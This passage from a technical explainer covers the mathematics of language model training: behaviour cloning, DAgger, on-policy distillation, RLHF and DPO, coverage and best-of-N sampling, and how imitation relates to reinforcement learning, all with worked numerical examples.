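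By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which fits the idea that a model relies less on its history when it recomputes each step.

In a second test, models received many words at once and had to add up the numbers in a single turn. The score was the longest list that a model could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every step is equally likely to fail, a score of six implies one error in 27 steps, and a score of 2,176 implies about one in 10,000. GPT-5 presumably wrote at least one token per number. If each token had a 1 per cent chance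 of an unrecoverable error, GPT-5 would almost never have added a list of that length correctly.

Reducing the error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises accuracy on single steps by only 0.9 percentage points, but by the formula for $n_{1/2}$ it raises the length at which a run has even odds of containing no errors from 69 steps to 693.

These results come from an artificial task that gives no credit for correcting a mistake later, though the researchers also found that models were influenced by their own errors on more realistic tests such as online shopping. More importantly for the theorems, the models' developers had trained them further after cloning, in some cases with reinforcement learning, so the results show how errors accumulate in finished models and cannot confirm or refute a bound on cloning alone.

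### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

If the trouble is that the record lacks the states a clone reaches by mistake, the obvious remedy is to collect examples there. The best-known method for this is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a clone on the recording.
2. Let the clone act, and save the states it reaches.
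3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep whichever clone performs best in validation.

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the demonstrator in effect judges each of the learner's actions and corrects those they disagree with. The learner stays in control, so its mistakes lead to the states where it needs corrections. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

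An older method trains a separate policy for each step, starting with the first, so that each one learns from the states the earlier policies produce. For a 500-token answer, this would require training 500 policies one after another, whereas DAgger trains a single policy for all steps.

DAgger's guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one mistake can add to the total task loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that *the policy itself* reaches, its extra loss over a text of length $H$ is at most $uH\varepsilon$. When a competent person could repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $H$. But $u$ can be as large as $H$ if a mistake is permanent, which makes the bound quadratic again.

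A model that writes a wrong sum can correct it in the next sentence, but a wrong command that deletes a file may be hard to undo. A model also can't correct the mistake of ending its answer too early until the user replies, because it writes nothing after the end token.

The method requires a lot of work from human demonstrators. Ten rounds with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would require them to choose the next token five million times. Each time, they would have to read unfinished text that somebody else wrote and that may already contain mistakes, which is much harder than writing a good answer from the beginning.

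### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation makes DAgger's idea affordable by using another language model, the teacher, in place of the person. For answers $y$ that the student writes, the usual loss adds up the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

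which equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers.

Suppose the student writes "17 + 25 = 41". A record of correct arithmetic contains no such state, so cloning does not teach the student what to do next. The teacher might give a probability of 60 per cent to the token "Wait", which would begin a correction, while the student gives it 1 per cent. If we consider only whether the next token is "Wait", the divergence is about 0.86. Training to reduce this divergence makes the student more likely to correct itself.

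The teacher also supplies more information than DAgger's expert, who names one action in each state. The teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the student learns which alternatives were acceptable as well as which was best. DAgger keeps all its earlier data, while on-policy distillation generates new text as the student changes, because old samples no longer reflect the states the student reaches.

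The main drawback of the method is the computation it requires. The student has to write every training answer one token at a time, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the answers already exist and the model can process all their tokens in parallel. The teacher can also process the student's finished answer in parallel, but it is often the larger model, so each token takes more computation. Developers also need the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling a model may not provide, and the two models need compatible vocabularies. DeepSeek used the method to merge more than ten specialist models, which shows that it is practical for a large developer but does not isolate its effect on long answers.

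Distillation does not remove misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues extend their lower bound to objectives that use the learner's own states, provided the objective sums a loss over tokens. The same problem arises with Models A and B. If the teacher gives wrong tokens a combined probability of 0.1 per cent, the distillation loss per token is about 0.060 for Model A and 0.041 for Model B, so minimising the loss still selects Model B, which fails on long answers.

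The teacher also needs to respond well to the student's mistakes. DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with an expert, and a language model may not be an expert when the text so far is full of errors. In the running-total experiment, models without reasoning became less accurate as the history filled with wrong answers, while models with reasoning did not. A teacher without reasoning could therefore train its student to continue an error instead of correcting it.

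## RLHF as policy improvement from a cloned start

RLHF needs only a judge who can tell which of two answers is better, whereas cloning and distillation need a demonstrator worth copying. Liu, Shi and Sun note that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

### The objective and its solution

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, which is the fine-tuned clone that training starts from, and $\rho$ for the distribution of training prompts. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

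$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the price of departing from the reference. Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one average:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

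The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term of $J$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

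Suppose the fine-tuned model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.6$, $0.3e\approx0.82$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.74$. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected score rises from 0.5 to 1.06 and the divergence is 0.30, so the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.77. Always giving the third answer would score 2, but its divergence would be $\log 10\approx2.30$, and the objective would fall to −0.30.

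| $\beta$ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

A fourth answer with a reference probability of zero would still have a probability of zero even if it scored 100. Neural networks rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. An answer with a probability of one in a billion needs a score about $21\beta$ higher than all the others for the best policy to give it half the time.

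### The Bayesian reading

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the clone as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Filtering the clone's answers gives the same distribution if each answer is accepted with probability $e^{(r-2)/\beta}$, where 2 is the highest score. With $\beta=1$, the filter accepts the first answer 14 per cent of the time, the second 37 per cent and the third always. Their shares among the accepted answers are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same as after training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that RLHF approximates this distribution with a network, while filtering draws samples from it directly.

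They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the third stage. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, which they call distribution collapse. They consider this undesirable even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a varied distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. As evidence, they cite a method that minimises the KL divergence in the other order and so is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. It gets comparable results, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates.

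The argument about a perfect reward is weak. If people value variety, a reward that perfectly captures their preferences includes it, so the policy with the highest reward will be varied. Collapse comes from rewards that score one answer at a time. A better reason for the penalty is that the reward model may be wrong about text unlike its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably.

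The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent for a single answer, but the choice between them matters when a second player writes part of the text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, and the proof requires a policy that can match any distribution over trajectories. An assistant's policy can't match every such distribution, because the assistant doesn't choose the user's tokens or wishes.

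In the egg example, an assistant that gives the time for a hard yolk at once is right for 60 per cent of users. Reweighting those conversations by $e^{r}$ would raise the share of users who want a hard yolk to $0.6e/(0.6e+0.4)$, or 80 per cent, but training the assistant does not change what users want. With the user's policy fixed, the correct solution averages over the user's replies before taking the exponential:

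$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$, minus later penalties, if the assistant continues with the best policy. This quantity comes from reinforcement learning, so Liu and colleagues' description of RLHF as policy learning is the better one for conversations with several turns.

Korbak and colleagues also list an observation that their account does not yet explain: during RLHF, the expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests a reason. For small changes, the gain in expected reward is approximately

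$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the variance of the scores under the reference policy. The formula is exact if those scores follow a normal distribution. In the example with $\beta=1$, it predicts a gain of 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. This would explain the observation if a model in training passes close to the best policies for smaller and smaller values of $\beta$, which nothing guarantees.

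### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the solution in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is optimal:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference. Write $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of an answer. The loss is then

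$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The three-answer example confirms that the policy contains the reward. After training with $\beta=1$, the log-ratio is $\log(0.343/0.1)\approx1.23$ for the third answer and $\log(0.379/0.3)\approx0.23$ for the second. The difference is 1, which is the difference between their scores.

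Each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. Each pair is weighted by how wrong the model's current ordering is. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a weight of one half. A pair that the model already orders correctly by two points has a weight of 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

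DPO combines features of the second and third stages. Like cloning, it maximises the likelihood of recorded data and doesn't require the model to generate text during training. But it fits the annotators' choices instead of a demonstrator's words, and its ideal solution is the RLHF policy.

That solution requires comparisons covering all the answers. If annotators compared only the second and third answers in the example, the loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of the first answer. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.052 and 0.048 would fit the comparisons as well as 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, although the policy with the first set of probabilities is worse than the reference. A separate reward model would also have to guess the first answer's score. In RLHF, however, the model writes new answers as it trains, so developers can notice that the first answer is becoming common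 and ask annotators about it.

### What the improvement guarantees

The reference policy has no penalty, so its objective equals its expected score. The best policy's objective is at least as high, even after subtracting its penalty, so its expected score cannot be lower than the reference's. RLHF improves the policy in this sense, with three qualifications.

It holds for the exact solution, but real training approximates that solution with one network for all prompts, and the objective averages over $\rho$. If 90 per cent of the prompts are about cooking and gain 0.2 points, while the other 10 per cent are about law and lose 1 point, the average still rises by 0.08. Prompts missing from the training set do not affect the objective.

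The score is also only an estimate of what people want. Suppose the third answer in the table sounds confident but is useless, so the true values of the three answers are 0, 1 and 0. The true expected reward is then the probability of the second answer. As $\beta$ falls, this probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and then drops to 0.02, while the learned score keeps rising. A moderate penalty is best here, but finding it requires some measure of quality other than the reward model.

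*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at the same divergence, explicit KL penalties increase the learned reward but not the true reward. It adds that the penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early at a chosen divergence. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not correct the model.

Annotators are another source of error. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time, and note that most such projects recruited only in the United States or Southeast Asia. Some patterns of preference do not fit any reward function. An answer can also win approval by changing what the user wants.

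### Coverage of the good answers

Even with a perfect reward, RLHF can only make use of good answers that the clone has a realistic chance of producing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this chance with the *coverage profile*. For a model $\hat\pi$ and a policy $\pi$ that it should cover, the profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

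where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts. It is the share of $\pi$'s answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than $\pi$ does. Despite the name, a low value is good.

The profile matters most directly for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a checker keeps the best. Suppose each prompt has one right answer, which $\pi$ always gives and the model gives with probability $p$. The ratio is then $1/p$, and the chance that $N$ draws include the right answer is $1-(1-p)^N$. That chance is at least 63 per cent if $p=1/N$, but only about 1 per cent if $p$ is a hundred times smaller. Best-of-N therefore fails mainly on prompts where $p$ is below $1/N$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ counts those prompts. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with a number of draws proportional to $N$, the shortfall in reward is of the same order as the coverage profile.

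The pre-training loss, or cross-entropy, measures something else. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is the *average* of the log-ratio, while the coverage profile describes its extreme values. The two can rank models differently, as in this invented example:

| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 5% on nine prompts in ten, 0.01% on the tenth | 2% on every prompt |
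| KL divergence | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Coverage profile at $N=200$ | 10% | 0% |
| Right with one draw | 4.5% | 2% |
| Right with the best of 200 draws | 90% | 98% |

The uneven model has the lower loss and does better with one draw, but the even model is the better starting point if a checker can choose among 200 draws.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-$N$ success about equally well for small $N$, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large $N$. When they varied the length of the answers, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while the final coverage did not depend on it.

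The bound $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\log(N/e)$ links coverage to divergence, but it is far too pessimistic. If the divergence over a whole answer is 5, the bound guarantees a coverage profile below 10 per cent only for $N$ above $10^{22}$. Chen and colleagues explain the gap with a small example. Suppose one answer makes up 0.1 per cent of the data distribution and the model learns from 500 examples. There is a 61 per cent chance that this answer never appears, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1 per cent of the distribution. Their main theorem extends this to general model classes and shows that maximum likelihood, the objective of cloning, can achieve good coverage even when the divergence is large.

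The theorem assumes realisability, which is doubtful for real language models. It also concerns coverage of the training data, which helps with a task only if the data include good answers to it. The link between coverage and success is a theorem for best-of-N, but Chen and colleagues say only that reinforcement learning is *thought* to need some form of coverage.

An experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues shows how reinforcement learning can use good coverage. The task is to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples include the running product at every step, and the rest give only the final answer. The model learned to write correct long solutions a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed the final answer directly, so sampling gave the right answer $0.25+0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$ of the time. At a temperature near 0, it always gave only a final answer and was right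 half the time, even after training on more than ten million examples.

Reinforcement learning raised this to 100 per cent almost at once. Long solutions are always right and short ones are right half the time, so retraining on correct answers doubles the odds of a long solution from 1:3 to 2:3, raising their share from 25 to 40 per cent. After the first number, the model at low temperature continues instead of stopping if the share $p$ of long solutions exceeds the share of guesses that begin with the same number, $(1-p)/2$. This happens once $p$ passes one third, so one round of retraining is enough.

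### Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

In that experiment, the clone could already solve the task in a few attempts, and training made the good method its usual one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied training with automatic checkers, not human preferences, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right.

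The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model of 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts ($k=128$). During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

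A model with many attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the starting model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The starting model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger teacher's written solutions beat its starting model at every $k$, so cloning a better demonstrator improved the model in a way that reinforcement learning did not.

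The objective does not explain why the trained models fell behind. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy changes the probability of a right answer from $p$ to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}\ge p.$$

An exact solution would therefore never lower pass@k on any problem, for any $k$, so the loss must come from the way training approximates that solution. With eight samples per problem, as Yue and colleagues used in their controlled runs, a problem with a 1 per cent success rate yields no right answer 92 per cent of the time. Training on other problems can meanwhile lower that success rate, and if it falls to 0.1 per cent, pass@256 drops from 92 to 23 per cent. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent this in practice. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

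Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, focus on problems where every sample fails. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so if they all earn 0, the reward gives no direction for the update. To address this, they first sample each problem up to 256 times to find those the model can barely solve or can't solve at all. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and finally apply reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times.

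Across five models of seven to eight billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model solves in 256 attempts. The result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the new method also clones a teacher. In that respect, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues.

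Reinforcement learning can go further without a teacher. Suppose a problem needs three steps and the model gets each one right 1 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so 256 samples will almost never include a solution. But if training on easier problems rewards each step separately, it might raise the success rate of every step to 90 per cent, and the model would then solve the hard problem 73 per cent of the time. The solution had a positive probability from the start, so the theory holds, but no practical amount of sampling would have found it. Whether reinforcement learning "exceeds" the base model therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even choosing tokens at random would succeed.

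*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and describes a middle position in which reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on tasks it can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", also suggests that reinforcement learning adds something small but real. Yue and colleagues tested openly available models with 2025 training methods, and they suggest that larger-scale training and multi-turn interaction might raise the limit they found. Their results are good evidence about those training runs but only weak evidence that the limit is permanent.

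### The three stages in a video game

If the stages of language model training are cloning followed by policy improvement, they should also work where no language is involved. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tried all of them on an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. The agent receives the screen image ten times a second and chooses buttons and joystick positions. Its task, which takes about ten seconds, is to cross an island from one of four starting places and reach a chosen one of three pads that launch players into the main arena.

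A network of 103 million parameters was pre-trained by cloning 9,875 hours of recorded human play. It then reached one of the pads in 56 per cent of 1,000 attempts, and it favoured the middle pad, as human players do. An agent acting at random never reached a pad. Fine-tuning on 300 good recordings, 100 for each pad, raised the success rate to 89 per cent. An agent trained only on those 300 recordings failed about twice as often. The pre-trained agent was also better at correcting itself after it strayed from the recorded routes, presumably because the larger record included more of the states it strayed into.

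Next, Jelley and colleagues generated preferences with a rule that ranked reaching the chosen pad above reaching another, ranked reaching none last, and favoured faster attempts. With about 100 comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's network predicted more than 90 per cent of the preferences correctly. They then ran a plain policy gradient for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play. They found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they updated only the network's last layer.

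The agent learned to go to the left pad reliably. When the right pad was rewarded instead, it succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time after the same training. The cause was poor coverage. Half of all attempts began at the two starting places on the right, but only 1 per cent of the fine-tuned agent's successful trips to the right pad began there. The agent almost never earned the reward from those places, so training had little to reinforce. The agent from before fine-tuning learned the two sides more evenly, though its final success rate was lower. Fine-tuning had improved the average result but made the agent a worse starting point for learning one of the later goals.

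Jelley and colleagues fixed the problem with another round of cloning. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the agent on the 20 per cent of its own attempts that the reward model scored highest. The agent then learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same day of training.

The preferences came from a rule, so the experiment does not test whether a reward model captures what people want. It also leaves out the second player, since nobody else's moves affected the route to the pad.

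## What still separates imitation from reinforcement learning

The last round of cloning in *Bleeding Edge* is hard to classify because the agent copied its own best attempts. Classifying methods like this requires a precise boundary between imitation and reinforcement learning.

### Two gradients, two differences

For whole answers $y$ to a prompt, cloning and reinforcement learning move the parameters in the directions

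$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Varying the two differences, who produced the text and the weight on it, gives four cases:

| Who wrote the text | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 1 | Behaviour cloning |
| Someone else | Reward | Filtered or reward-weighted cloning |
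| The model | 1 | No change on average |
| The model | Reward | Policy gradient |

The third row follows from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. If training raises the log-probability of every sample with equal weight, the updates cancel on average, since $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0$. So training on the model's own text has no effect on average unless the weights favour some answers over others. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies this to SPIN, a method that treats a demonstrator's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. It proves that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected update as ordinary fine-tuning.

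Weights can also be negative, and their effect then depends heavily on whether the model generates the text during training or learns from recorded text. If a recorded failure has weight −1, training can raise the objective without limit by driving that answer's probability towards zero. When the model generates the text, an answer that has become very rare is hardly ever sampled again, which limits the damage. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the simple remedy of deleting failures from recorded text. The objective then has a ceiling, but the model also stays closer to the policy that produced the data, so developers have to collect new samples sooner.

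Some researchers remove the first difference algebraically. If the demonstrator's answer is $y^*$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. *GFT* (2026) concludes that supervised fine-tuning is a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. The identity is correct, but the variance belongs to a procedure that nobody runs. A model that gives $y^*$ a probability of $10^{-20}$ would never sample it, whereas fine-tuning computes the left side directly from the demonstration.

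*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes cancelling the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. A recorded token with a probability of 1 per cent then gets a hundredth of its usual update. The abstract reports better results than standard fine-tuning on difficult mathematics and code benchmarks. The change makes sense if surprising tokens are mostly noise, but it would make it very hard to teach a model a phrase it almost never produces, such as "I don't know". It also changes the training objective from the average log-probability of the recorded tokens to their average probability.

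### Log-probability as a reward

Liu and colleagues' log-probability reward would make cloning a case of reinforcement learning only if maximising it gave the same policy as cloning.

Suppose that demonstrators answer a certain prompt in one of two ways, the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the first answer. Cloning maximises $0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0.6$. A reinforcement learner that receives the log of the *demonstrators'* probability as its reward maximises

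$$q\log0.6+(1-q)\log0.4.$$

This is linear in $q$ and highest at $q=1$, so the learner always gives the first answer, which has the higher reward. The objective has no term that rewards variety. Adding the entropy of the model's own distribution, $-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$, restores the split.

| Probability of the first answer | Cloning objective | Expected log-probability | The same plus entropy |
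|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | **−0.67** | −0.67 | **0** |
| 0.8 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −∞ | **−0.51** | −0.51 |

Liu and colleagues can also be read as using the log-probability under the model being trained as the reward, but this reading is worse. The expected reward is then the negative of the model's entropy, and any policy that always gives the same answer maximizes it, whether or not the demonstrators liked that answer. Adding an entropy bonus makes the objective zero for every policy, leaving no training signal.

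The usual RLHF penalty does not restore the split either. If the clone is the reference policy and $\beta=1$, the best policy is proportional to the clone's probability $p$ multiplied by $e^{\log p}=p$, or $p^2$. The split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69 to 31 per cent, the same as sampling from the clone at a temperature of one half.

Raw log-probability also tends to favour shorter answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores −0.2 and a hundred-token answer scores −10.5. Even if demonstrators usually write long answers, each particular long answer is rare because there are so many possible ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried using a fine-tuned model's log-probability as the reward for further training, with four models of four to eight billion parameters and three sets of prompts. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, GPT-4o preferred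 the fine-tuned model to the one with the extra training, whose win rate was as low as 40 per cent.

### The order of the divergence

The last column of the table is a KL divergence with its sign reversed. Write $p$ for the demonstrators' distribution. Then

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\log p(y)]+\mathcal H(\pi)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy. Cloning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, so the two methods minimise the same measure in opposite orders. Either one is lowest when $\pi=p$, so both methods give the 60:40 split. A model that cannot represent $p$ has to compromise, and then the order decides what kind of mistake it makes.

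Suppose that 60 per cent of demonstrators answer "New York" and the rest "Los Angeles", that each name is two tokens, and that a very limited model chooses its second token without reference to its first. Cloning gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.6 each. The model therefore writes "New York" 36 per cent of the time, "Los Angeles" 16 per cent, and "New Angeles" or "Los York" the other 48 per cent. Under the reverse KL divergence, either of these non-existent cities has a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy is to write "New York" every time.

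Neither compromise is right in general. The clone covers everything the demonstrators said but also produces nonsense, while the entropy-regularised learner produces only sensible answers and omits "Los Angeles". If the model could take its first token into account when choosing its second, $p$ would be realisable, and both methods would return "New York" 60 per cent of the time and "Los Angeles" 40 per cent.

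Cloning needs only samples from $p$, while the reversed order needs $p$'s probability for whatever the model writes, including "New Angeles", which no demonstration contains. On-policy distillation gets that probability from a teacher model. With human demonstrators, it has to be estimated, which is the usual reason for learning a reward.

### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the methods from the side of reinforcement learning. The argument needs data from a fixed policy $\mu$ and a reward $R$ that is never negative. For any positive number $u$, $u\ge1+\log u$. Setting $u=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ gives

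$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[R(y)]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right].$$

Only the term $\mathbb E_\mu[R\log\pi]$ depends on the model. If $R$ is 1 for answers a curator keeps and 0 for those the curator discards, this term is proportional to the log-likelihood of the kept answers. Fine-tuning on curated data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

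*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls the bound loose. It is exact when $\pi=\mu$ and loosens as the model moves away from $\mu$. Suppose the curator keeps a share $k$ of the answers and the model learns to produce only those. The true expected reward is then 1, while the bound is $k(1+\log(1/k))$, which equals 0.995 if the curator keeps 90 per cent of the answers, 0.60 if 25 per cent and 0.06 if 1 per cent.

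In that example, the loose bound does no harm, since the policy that maximises it also earns the full reward. It does harm when some answers earn partial reward. Suppose $\mu$ gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. Reward-weighted cloning shifts the split to 2:1 and raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.83, but goes no further. Reinforcement learning would continue until the model always gave the better answer. Cloning can approach that result if the model keeps generating new data, because a second round changes the split to 4:1 and a third to 8:1.

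Qin and Springenberg's improvement weights each recorded answer by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$. If training treats this ratio as a constant when computing each update, the update is exactly the policy gradient, estimated from someone else's text. In practice the ratios can be huge or tiny, so the method clips them. The comparison in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses clip settings of 0.2 and 1.8. Clipping makes training steadier, but the update no longer exactly matches the policy gradient.

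Datasets of human demonstrations rarely include the rejected answers. The theorem still applies if we assume that a curator accepted every answer in the dataset and treat each acceptance as a reward, but that reward then rests on an assumption about why the dataset exists.

### The reward inside a clone

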